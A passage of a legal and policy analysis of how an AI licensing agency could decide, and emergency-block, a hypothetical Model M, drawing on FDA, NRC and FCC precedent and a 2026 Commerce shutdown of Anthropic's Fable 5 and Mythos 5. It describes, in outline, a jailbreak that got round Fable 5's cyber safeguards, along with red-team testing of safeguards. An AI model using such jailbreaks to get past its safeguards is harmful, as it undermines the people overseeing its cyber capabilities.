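| Comparison | They should compare their product with others and explain their choice | Required a comparison with tobacco-flavored products | A natural consequence of the guidance |
| Type of device | It would concentrate enforcement on flavored cartridges | Refused sweet flavors for every device | No change, and good reasons even if there was one |
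| Marketing plans | They were critical | Did not evaluate them | The FDA no longer disputed the error, so the Fifth Circuit must decide whether it mattered |

The companies had weak evidence even by the standard they thought applied. Their literature review found too little research to tell whether flavors help people quit. The FDA also found that Vapetasia's survey was not adequately tied to the company's products.

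Alito described the FDA as "feeling its way toward a final stance" and as unable or unwilling to tell applicants exactly what to provide. Justice Sotomayor joined his opinion but objected to that description because she thought the FDA had reasonably left companies some flexibility.

### Fair notice and consistency

An AI agency would have much the same freedom. Suppose it lets developers test their safeguards in any rigorous way, and M's developer submits results from 10,000 automated attacks. The agency can refuse to license M because no human experts tried to break the safeguards, if it explains why automated attacks miss too much. But if it had told developers that automated attacks were enough, it would have to acknowledge the change and consider what the developer had spent relying on that advice.

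This gives officials a reason to keep their guidance vague, since they can't contradict a commitment they never made. But after *Vanda*, a vague standard also makes it harder for them to refuse a hearing.

Developers have a stronger claim to advance notice when the agency punishes them. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out about $1.2 million in fines on ABC television stations for seven seconds of nudity in a police drama, because the FCC had not told broadcasters that such a brief shot could be indecent. An agency that refused to license M under a new standard would therefore have a stronger legal position than one that fined its developer for failing to meet it.

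*Wages* left several questions open. The Court assumed without deciding that the limits on changing position apply to informal guidance. It did not decide whether the companies had a separate due process right to clear notice, or exactly when a court can overlook an agency's mistake as harmless. The FDA argued that it would have refused the applications anyway, because it had refused other companies after reading very similar marketing plans. The Court thought the Fifth Circuit had been too strict in rejecting that argument, but it also doubted the FDA's broad version of it.

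The Court also declined to decide whether the FDA should have made its comparison requirement by rulemaking. On August 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* that it should have. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the requirement was a rule, whatever the FDA called it, because it bound the agency to one course of action and applied to an unlimited number of future applicants. The court threw out the refusals in seven consolidated cases and told the FDA to reconsider the requirement, adopt it through notice and comment, or find another lawful procedure.

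The FDA had relied on *Chenery*. Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, from the law firm that represented the companies, explains that the court thought none of the reasons for deciding case by case applied. The court concluded that the FDA had developed its standard internally and applied it without exception, rather than working it out from the facts of one application and then extending it to similar ones.

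Earlier in 2026, another Fifth Circuit panel had taken a different view, calling the standard "a balancing test, not a ban," as the FDA Law Blog reports, and holding that the tobacco statute's own rulemaking procedure did not apply. If the FDA did weigh each application, it is hard to see why the standard needed notice and comment. The judges in *NicQuid* doubted that it had, given the agency's internal memoranda and long run of refusals.

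*NicQuid* binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, and it leaves *Chenery* intact. An AI agency can still refuse M on a ground it has never used before, if that ground comes from the evidence about M. But if a manager had told staff to refuse every model without a certain test, and they had done so for a year, the refusal would be vulnerable in court because the agency would have been applying a policy it should have published.

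### Taking an issue out of the hearing

Once an agency has made a rule, it can refuse to reargue the rule in each case. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956), the FCC had adopted a rule that no company could own more than five television stations. Storer already owned five and had applied for another in Miami. The FCC rejected that application without a hearing on the day it adopted the rule, although the statute promised applicants a "full hearing" before a refusal. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, reasoning that Congress did not want the FCC to hold a hearing for an applicant that plainly broke a valid rule, unless the applicant gave adequate reasons for waiving or changing it.

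Ownership limits are easy to apply because they only require counting. *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) is a better guide for AI because it involved a prediction about an individual. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits because of a bad back and high blood pressure. She could not return to her old job, so officials had to decide whether there was other work she could do. They had previously relied on vocational experts to answer this question at individual hearings, but the experts gave inconsistent answers about similar people.

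In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a table. An official finds out a claimant's age, education, work experience and how much she can lift and carry, then looks up whether enough suitable jobs exist in the national economy. Campbell was 52, had a limited education and could do light work. According to the table, enough jobs existed for such a person, so she was not disabled.

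The Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had required the government to name specific jobs Campbell could do. She received the individual decision about her own abilities that she was entitled to, but the number of jobs in the economy was the same for everybody. She could also have argued that the table did not fit her case.

In 1991, ACUS wrote that agencies had broadly asserted the power to use this kind of rulemaking to resolve issues that recur in hearings. It is harder to say how far that power extends when the general fact is itself very uncertain.

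### The nuclear waste table

The NRC provided the best test of that question. A federal statute requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, and opponents of nuclear plants wanted each licensing hearing to consider the radioactive waste the new plant would produce. But the effects of mining uranium and storing waste are much the same for any reactor of a given size. The NRC's predecessor therefore put them in a table, known as Table S-3, which lists the land and water used, and the pollution and radioactivity released, in fueling a typical reactor for a year and disposing of the waste. A licensing board would add these figures to the plant's other drawbacks without debating them again.

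The agency adopted the table in 1974, after a hearing where people could speak and submit documents but not cross-examine anyone. Its evidence on disposing of the most dangerous waste was mostly a 20-page statement by one official. The D.C. Circuit thought the procedures were too weak for such an important question. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed because the agency had provided at least the procedures the APA requires, and judges generally can't demand more. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the evidence supported the table.

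By then, the NRC was revising the table, but it still assumed that no waste would ever escape once workers had sealed it deep underground, probably in a layer of salt. The NRC knew this was uncertain, since water might get in or someone might drill into the repository centuries later. The D.C. Circuit struck the table down again because it kept licensing boards from considering these possibilities when they decided whether to allow a reactor.

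In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the table. Justice O'Connor pointed out that the NRC had openly discussed the uncertainty and concluded that it was too small to change the decision on any one reactor. The zero was only one figure in a table that overstated some other releases, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. She wrote that because the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science," a court "must generally be at its most deferential."

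An AI agency could use the same method for the theft of model weights. Nobody knows how often a well-protected developer will lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. The agency could study the question once, decide that the risk is tolerable if a developer meets a stated security standard, and tell its hearing officers to treat the risk as zero in those cases. The officers would then check only whether each developer meets the standard.

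*Baltimore Gas* gives this rule decent support, with two reservations. First, the NRC used its zero for an environmental assessment and still had to find separately that each reactor was safe to operate. An AI agency that used a zero to decide whether M was safe would be relying on it much more heavily, so it should compensate with caution elsewhere, as the NRC did. Second, the agency would have to show that it had considered the uncertainty, which means publishing what it knows about past thefts.

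### Sorting the questions about Model M

In the 1984 case about emergency rehearsals, the D.C. Circuit stopped the NRC from removing the issue from licensing hearings. Rehearsals differed from plant to plant, while waste disposal is nearly the same for all plants. An AI licensing agency can similarly separate questions that differ from model to model from those that are nearly the same for all models.

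| Question | Where to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers count | Rule | The choice is a policy for all models |
| Whether a test measures one of those dangers | Rule | The answer depends mostly on the test |
| What score makes safeguards necessary | Rule | Somebody must choose an acceptable risk, and it should be the same for everyone |
| What criminals can already do without M | Rule, with frequent updates | The facts are the same whichever developer applies |
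| M's score | Order | Only M's results can show it |
| Whether M's safeguards work | Order | Developers use different safeguards, and change them |
| Whether M's developer can protect the weights | Order | Security differs between companies |
| Whether the test suits an unusual model | Order on a waiver request | The agency can't foresee every design |

Suppose a rule requires strong safeguards on any model that completes at least 40 of 100 standard hacking tasks, and M completes 52. Without the rule, the agency would need evidence in the record for Order O that hacking ability is dangerous, that these tasks predict real attacks, and that 40 is a sensible threshold. Each point could take days of expert testimony, and the agency might have to repeat the process for twenty models a year, perhaps with different results.

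Under the rule, the record can consist mainly of M's test logs, proof that the evaluators followed the required procedure, and the results of attempts to break M's safeguards. The developer can still argue that the evaluators gave M improper hints on fifteen tasks, so its true score might be as low as 37, but it can argue that the test is a poor guide to real attacks only if it can explain why M in particular should get a waiver.

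Under a rule, developers lose any chance they would have had to cross-examine the test's designers at a formal hearing, and a company founded after the rule took effect could not have commented on it. The agency can make this fairer by letting developers question the designers before it adopts the rule. The questioning would take a few days once, rather than a few days for every model.

### When the test goes out of date

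A test that is good when the agency adopts it might be poor a year later. Developers could train their models on similar tasks, which would raise scores without changing what the models can do to a real bank. A new technique could also let a model with a score of 30 attack networks that the test's designers thought were safe from it. The agency would then have to go through notice and comment again to replace the test.

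It could avoid this by writing only general criteria into the rule, for example that a test must be realistic and use tasks the model has not seen. But then the two sides would argue in M's hearing about whether a given test meets the criteria, which the rule was meant to prevent. A better compromise is to name the test in the rule, require a review every six months, and let the rule expire if nobody renews it.

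The agency should also avoid promising a license to every model that passes the test. If the rule makes passing necessary but not sufficient, the agency can still refuse M because of a danger that the test misses, and rely on *Chenery* when it does. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Wages*. The FDA had concentrated its enforcement on cartridges without promising to leave other devices alone, so it was free to act when young people's habits changed. This approach would give the developer less certainty, and the agency would need real evidence about M to refuse a license on this ground.

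A general finding can also hold up every license that depends on it if a court rejects it. The NRC relied for years on a finding that the country would have a permanent place to store nuclear waste when it needed one. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected the latest version, partly because the agency had not considered what would happen if the government never built a repository. The NRC then held back final decisions on reactor licenses for about two years while it wrote a replacement. If an AI agency had only one test and established its validity by rule, it might be unable to license any model after a court struck down the rule. Approving two tests, with separate evidence for each, would be safer.

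### When rival models carry the same risk

M's developer may concede that M is dangerous but complain that a competitor's model, N, is just as dangerous and still on sale. Whether this complaint helps depends mostly on whether the agency has already decided about N.

A developer will probably lose if it objects only that the agency acted against its model, M, before acting against similar models. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the FTC had ordered a maker of car parts to stop giving some customers illegal discounts. The company said its competitors gave similar discounts and it would suffer badly if it had to stop first. The Supreme Court left the timing to the FTC unless the agency clearly abused its discretion. An agency with limited staff has to start somewhere, and it may have good reasons to start with M, such as a report that criminals are already using it.

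If the agency has licensed N and refused M, it needs to explain the difference. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the FCC had refused to renew a radio station's license because its owners had produced rigged television quiz shows, but it had renewed the licenses of NBC, which had broadcast some of them. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the FCC had not explained why it treated them so differently. In *Bracco Diagnostics v. Shalala* (1997), a federal trial court stopped the FDA from regulating one company's injected ultrasound agent as a medical device while putting competitors' very similar products through the more expensive process for drugs.

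The agency can briefly explain why it licensed N but refused M. N might have scored 55 on the hacking test and M only 52, but N's safeguards might have survived a month of attacks while M's failed in an afternoon. Or N's developer might sell it only to banks. The agency could also say that it licensed N before it understood the danger, as long as it admitted that its view had changed and reconsidered N's license. But it would be arbitrary to refuse M for its score alone without explaining why N was licensed with a higher one.

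The FDA may soon face an argument like this about e-cigarettes. It refused many sweet flavors for lack of evidence that they helped smokers more than tobacco flavor did. It then authorized its first fruit-flavored products, even though an agency memorandum found them not significantly better than tobacco-flavored ones, according to the headline of ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026). A company that the FDA refused earlier could reasonably ask what had changed. The agency might have a good answer, for instance if the new products were harder for children to use.

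M's developer can also argue that blocking M achieves nothing because criminals will use N instead. This argument is less about fairness than about whether O would work, and the agency should answer it even if it has never considered N before. If N is equally capable and anyone can download it, blocking M may prevent very few attacks. The agency could still say that M is cheaper to use or that it plans to act against N next. But it can't explain an order against M alone by giving a reason that applies equally to all such models, like the unpredictability that came up in the Claude cases.

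A developer that wins a claim of unequal treatment may still not get to release its model. The court would normally send the case back to the agency, which could treat the two models alike by blocking N as well.

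## Can the government block a model first and hold the hearing later?

The government can sometimes block a model first and hold the hearing later. Even the fastest schedule described so far takes weeks, and criminals may already be using Model M when an official learns that its safeguards don't work. For more than a century, the Supreme Court has let officials act first in an emergency if the owner can contest the decision soon afterward. In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and stopped two of Anthropic's models within hours, under an export-control law that exempts most of the department's decisions from the APA.

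### From spoiled poultry to an indicted banker

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had rotted. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food at once. The warehouse company said the poultry was wholesome and would keep for another three months, and refused to hand it over. The inspectors then stopped the company from receiving or delivering any goods.

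In the US Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that there was no emergency, because poultry in cold storage could wait for a hearing, and that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence. The Court upheld the ordinance anyway. Justice Peckham wrote that the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner, who could sue them afterward. The inspectors could act without first proving that the food was unfit to eat, but they would have to prove it to a jury if the owner sued. Closing the whole warehouse, with its admittedly good food, seemed to Peckham "arbitrary and wholly indefensible."

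M's developer would have trouble winning damages from federal officials today, because they have broad immunity. The developer therefore depends more on a prompt hearing from the agency than the poultry's owner did.

The US Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981) is the best guide to what a procedure for blocking a model before a hearing should include. In 1972 a dam made of coal waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people. Congress later told the Interior Department to order a mine to stop immediately if a violation put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days. The order lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine, and the operator could also have a formal hearing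 and go to court.

A trial judge had found the criteria too subjective, partly because the department had later overturned three such orders against one company. The Supreme Court disagreed. The rules defined a danger as imminent if a rational person would refuse to be exposed to it for the time it took to fix, and the Court thought this definition was specific enough. It took the three reversals as evidence that the review worked, though it said a pattern of abuse might be a different case. For M, an official could ask whether a sensible bank would leave its network exposed for the week the developer needs to repair M's filters.

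In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court considered how long the government can delay the hearing. A grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which then suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking and a decision within another 60. The Court unanimously held that 90 days was not too long, largely because the grand jury had found probable cause independently of the FDIC. It warned that a longer delay could be unconstitutional, depending on the harm to the person, the government's reason for the delay and the chance that the first decision was wrong.

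One company's report that it has broken M's safeguards is much weaker than an indictment. The agency could more easily justify making the developer wait for a hearing if a government laboratory that had no part in the complaint reproduced the result before the agency blocked M.

### Emergency powers over drugs and reactors

The drug statute lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if the secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health." The secretary must make this decision personally, notify the company promptly and offer it an expedited hearing, but the statute sets no date for the hearing.

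Secretary Joseph Califano first used this power in July 1977, against a diabetes pill called phenformin. It sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. Officials estimated that the drug was killing between dozens and hundreds of Americans a year. The FDA had already proposed to withdraw it, but patients would have kept taking it during the ordinary proceeding. Califano gave doctors 90 days to switch patients to other treatments.

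Doctors who wanted to keep prescribing phenformin sued. They argued that "imminent hazard" meant a sudden crisis, whereas doctors had known about this danger for years. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), a federal trial court in Washington refused to stop the suspension. It accepted Califano's approach of considering how serious the harm was and how likely it was to occur before the ordinary proceeding ended. He had also considered the risk to patients who lost the drug, the chance that the FDA would eventually withdraw it, and whether anything short of suspension would protect the public. The FDA withdrew phenformin permanently in November 1978.

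On this reading, a danger is imminent if it will probably do serious harm before the agency can finish a hearing. An AI agency that could finish a hearing in two months would therefore find it harder to justify skipping one than the FDA did. The agency could still block M before anyone had used it in an attack if it had good evidence that attacks were likely within those two months.

The NRC has a similar power under section 2.202 of its regulations. It can suspend a license immediately by order if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was willful. It must state its reasons. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

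A company that receives such an order can demand a hearing and ask for an early ruling on whether the order should stay in effect until then. To win that ruling, it has to show that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. Adequate evidence means roughly enough trustworthy information for a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges, a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. The NRC staff have five days to answer, and the judges must then rule quickly. The full hearing has no fixed date, and the plant stays closed in the meantime.

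### Friday, June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was a version of the company's Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to block cyberattacks. Mythos 5 itself went only to a limited group. The government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

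Within days, researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak," a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Officials called Anthropic on June 12. They say the company brushed off their concerns, but a source close to Anthropic said that on the first call officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

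Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. "Until further notice," he wrote, the company needed an individual license to export either model anywhere or to transfer it to any "foreign person," according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

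Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously export without one. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, can use such a letter to impose a requirement immediately, without notice and comment. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

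Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two sources of authority cited in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the government to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick mentioned this risk but gave no facts to support it. The regulation also concerns particular countries, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

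### What Anthropic knew

That night Anthropic published its account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which this technique found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

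Anthropic conceded that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model, and that someone would probably find a broad one for Fable 5 eventually. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks limited or difficult to develop, and to watch for people using them. It said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new model. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process based on technical facts.

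David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, was much more alarmed. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Evaluators could have tested how dangerous the jailbreak was. If GPT-5.5 had found the same flaws in the same code, the demonstration would have been a poor reason to block Fable 5 alone. But if the jailbreak also worked on harder targets, Anthropic's comparison would not have captured the danger.

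Anthropic could respond to the demonstration it had seen, but it had to guess whether the government was relying on anything else. It wrote that it had reviewed a report it "believe[d]" was the basis for the directive.

The government's reasons also varied. Lutnick's letter referred to foreign military intelligence. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government hardened its own national security systems (*Scoop*, 2026). Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. These reasons are compatible, but they call for different evidence and remedies. Better filters would help keep foreign spies from misusing Fable 5, but Anthropic could do nothing to harden the government's networks.

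### Eighteen days

Anthropic's engineers and government officials then talked almost every day. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that they had made "significant progress." He dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, the weaker model. The difference made some sense, because a short list of trusted organizations is easier to supervise than the general public.

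On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks they "now presented." Anthropic said it would bring back Fable 5 with new classifiers that would block more cybersecurity tasks and, for a while, some ordinary coding. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) adds that the company promised to give the government access to models and safeguards before release and to share information about jailbreaks. It was not clear which of these changes had persuaded the officials.

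In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) criticized the government for having no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies for them. The episode supports his criticism about remedies. The government could have started by asking for the new filters, which was apparently close to the eventual outcome. However, the government says it did first ask Anthropic to fix the problem.

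### Why there was no ordinary record

When the Department of War excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk, it had to file its administrative record in court, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim." Commerce never had to show a court its record for the June letter. Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly all export-control functions from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of the APA. The exemption removes notice and comment, formal hearings, the warning before suspending a license, and both tests courts use to review an agency's facts. The only two exceptions concern civil penalties, so Commerce could require Anthropic to get a license without any hearing but would have had to offer a formal hearing before fining it for not having a license.

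The statute does not exempt Commerce from section 552, the Freedom of Information Act. But that act itself exempts classified documents and trade secrets, and a request would rarely produce anything useful within 18 days.

A company can still sue by arguing that an export control is *ultra vires*, or beyond the agency's legal power, but it will almost always lose. The D.C. Circuit compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass" in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx had objected that Commerce was holding it responsible for illegal shipments even if it had not known about them. The court said a challenger must show that the agency openly exceeded a clear limit set by Congress, not just that it made an ordinary mistake of law or fact.

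The D.C. Circuit decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) eleven days later. Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on its export blacklist for using forced labor, which the company denied. The company argued that the provision creating the list didn't mention human rights. The court replied that another provision lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, unless the law prohibits it. The court also gave the government extra deference because the case involved national security and foreign policy.

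Anthropic's best argument would have been that answering a foreigner's questions over the internet doesn't export the model. In three opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export controls when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. This argument might well have won under ordinary review, but after *FedEx* and *Changji*, a court could think Commerce had misread the statute and still refuse to block its action.

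Another argument concerned procedure. Section 4817 refers to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether he had followed that process. They also asked what facts showed a risk of military intelligence use, who had tested the models, and whether unrestricted models could do the same things. Other questions were whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the controls and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the controls lifted. In an ordinary case, the administrative record would answer many of these questions.

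In July, BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. He explained that "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). That explanation is reasonable for section 744.22, but less so for section 4817. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and that BIS had relied on "our evaluation of the risks." Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a different part of Commerce.

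### Which claims survive

Anthropic never sued over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The legal technology company, which had employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the suit after the models became available again, so no judge ruled on the letter's legality. Legion's lawyer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

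Legion would have had a weak due process claim in any case. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, because they were affected only indirectly. A model's customers are in a similar position. The developer has a stronger claim, and the APA exemption does not remove it. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the APA did not allow a court to review the dismissal itself. The trial court also ruled on FedEx's due process claim, though FedEx lost.

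The government could argue that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as the Supreme Court said in a 1904 case about imported tea. That argument would be reasonable for customers abroad, but weaker for foreign engineers at Anthropic's offices or for American customers who lost access because the company could not separate them from foreigners. If the developer has a protected interest, a court would compare the letter with emergency powers that provide for a hearing afterward.

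| Power | What officials need | What the owner gets afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a mine | Immediate danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm | An answer on temporary relief in 5 days; the order lapses after 30 days without a hearing |
| Suspending an indicted banker | An indictment and a possible threat to depositors or to confidence in the bank | A hearing within 30 days of asking, and a decision within 60 more |
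| Suspending a drug | An imminent hazard to public health | An expedited hearing, with no fixed date |
| Suspending a reactor license | A safety or public interest need, or a willful violation, with adequate evidence | A quick ruling on whether the order stays in effect, and a full hearing later |
| The June 12 letter | An unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A chance to apply for a license, with no guaranteed hearing |

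The letter had no expiration date, and Anthropic had no right to an independent decision-maker. Companies had more protection under the 1979 export statute, as printed in the U.S. Code (2000). A company could appeal a temporary ban on its exports to an administrative law judge, who made a recommendation within ten working days. The secretary then had five working days to decide.

A court would probably have allowed the first few days of the shutdown, especially since the D.C. Circuit later accepted notice after the fact in the supply chain case. The government could also have argued that daily talks with officials gave Anthropic a real chance to respond. This argument would have weakened each week that the company went without seeing the evidence.

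A developer might also bring First Amendment claims. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* recounts that critics of the June letter called it "a prior restraint on expression." If a court agreed that releasing a model is protected speech, the developer could rely on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unprotected. But courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech, and the government would reply that it was controlling a hacking tool.

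Anthropic could instead have claimed that the government was punishing it for its public views. It could have cited Hegseth's public celebration of the export control and reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government could have responded by citing Amazon's finding and its own decision to lift the controls once Anthropic added filters.

A claim for compensation looks weakest. In *Hodel*, the Court also rejected the mine owners' argument that the law had taken their property, because the law left them other economically viable uses of their land. Similarly, an 18-day pause left Anthropic with valuable models.

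### Speed, secrecy and mistakes

The government had good reason to act quickly if it believed the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed. Fable 5 was already public, and anyone who learned the technique could have used it that evening. A developer losing millions of dollars a day also has a reason to play down a problem. But the need for speed justifies only the first few days of a block. Suppose the government receives twenty alarming reports a year, each about a different model, and five are correct. If it blocks each reported model for 18 days, the fifteen harmless models lose a total of 270 days. If it blocks each one for three days and then accurately sorts the real dangers from the false alarms, the harmless models lose 45 days and the public is just as safe.

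Secrecy is harder to defend. Officials should keep a working jailbreak from the public, but that doesn't justify keeping it from the developer, which already has the model and usually wants to fix the flaw. If the evidence also includes classified intelligence, the government can share the substance of that intelligence in the ways the Ninth Circuit suggested in *Al Haramain*.

The risk of error is also greater when the report comes from another company. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but the next report might come from a competitor. A developer that sees the test behind a report can usually spot a basic mistake in it within a day.

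Congress could let an AI agency block M for a week under the NRC's standard of adequate evidence, require the agency to give the developer the full test method on the first day, and have the order lapse unless someone outside the original complaint reproduces the result. (The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, covered in the next section, are another approach.) Congress should also decide who has the burden of proof after the week ends. Chicago's inspectors had to prove that the poultry was rotten. Anthropic lawfully offered Fable 5 on the morning of June 12, but then had to apply for permission to keep offering it, so the model could have stayed unavailable if the evidence had been evenly balanced.

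## What proof do current AI laws and bills require before one model can be blocked?

In June 2026, Anthropic had to apply for permission to keep offering its models, and the Commerce Department didn't have to prove its case to anyone. Congress has not yet passed a law for that kind of decision. The bills before Congress and a law in force in the European Union (EU) differ on who must prove what about Model M.

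The most detailed American text is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action as of September. The provisions described here are from the July text, which Congress could still change.

### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

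Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of the ways the bill lists. It might provide help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

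The Secretary therefore needs to find only a material risk of a disaster, even if one is unlikely, and the bill gives no minimum probability. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so "imminent" is a weaker requirement than it sounds. When the health secretary suspended phenformin, a court accepted that the question was how much harm the drug would probably do before an ordinary proceeding ended. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could argue that M presents the risk today even if nobody is likely to use it in an attack for a year.

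The definition is narrow in other ways. If criminals used M to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 small businesses, the total would be $2 billion, but the Secretary would struggle to call the thefts a single incident. Section 8 also doesn't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous it is.

M's developer might argue, as Anthropic did in June, that a competitor's public model can do the same things. The bill partly supports this argument, because help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available." But the bill's exception for public information covers only sources "other than a foundation model," which suggests that the availability of one AI model isn't meant to excuse another. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

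The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must first apply them to M and attach the results as a technical assessment. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods. A Secretary who never publishes any can block M without a technical assessment, and so has some reason not to publish them. The bill gives officials 180 days to write several other rules, and Congress could easily add a similar deadline for publishing these methods.

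Some of the evidence might come from private assessors. The bill requires the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to examine how they manage catastrophic risks. If the organization decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A referral would be good evidence, because the organization knows the model well and has little to gain from accusing its own client.

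Those organizations must also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to make that comparison. But the Secretary can limit an order to particular users or uses, so an order could keep M from the public while leaving it available to hospitals.

### Forty-five days, then ninety

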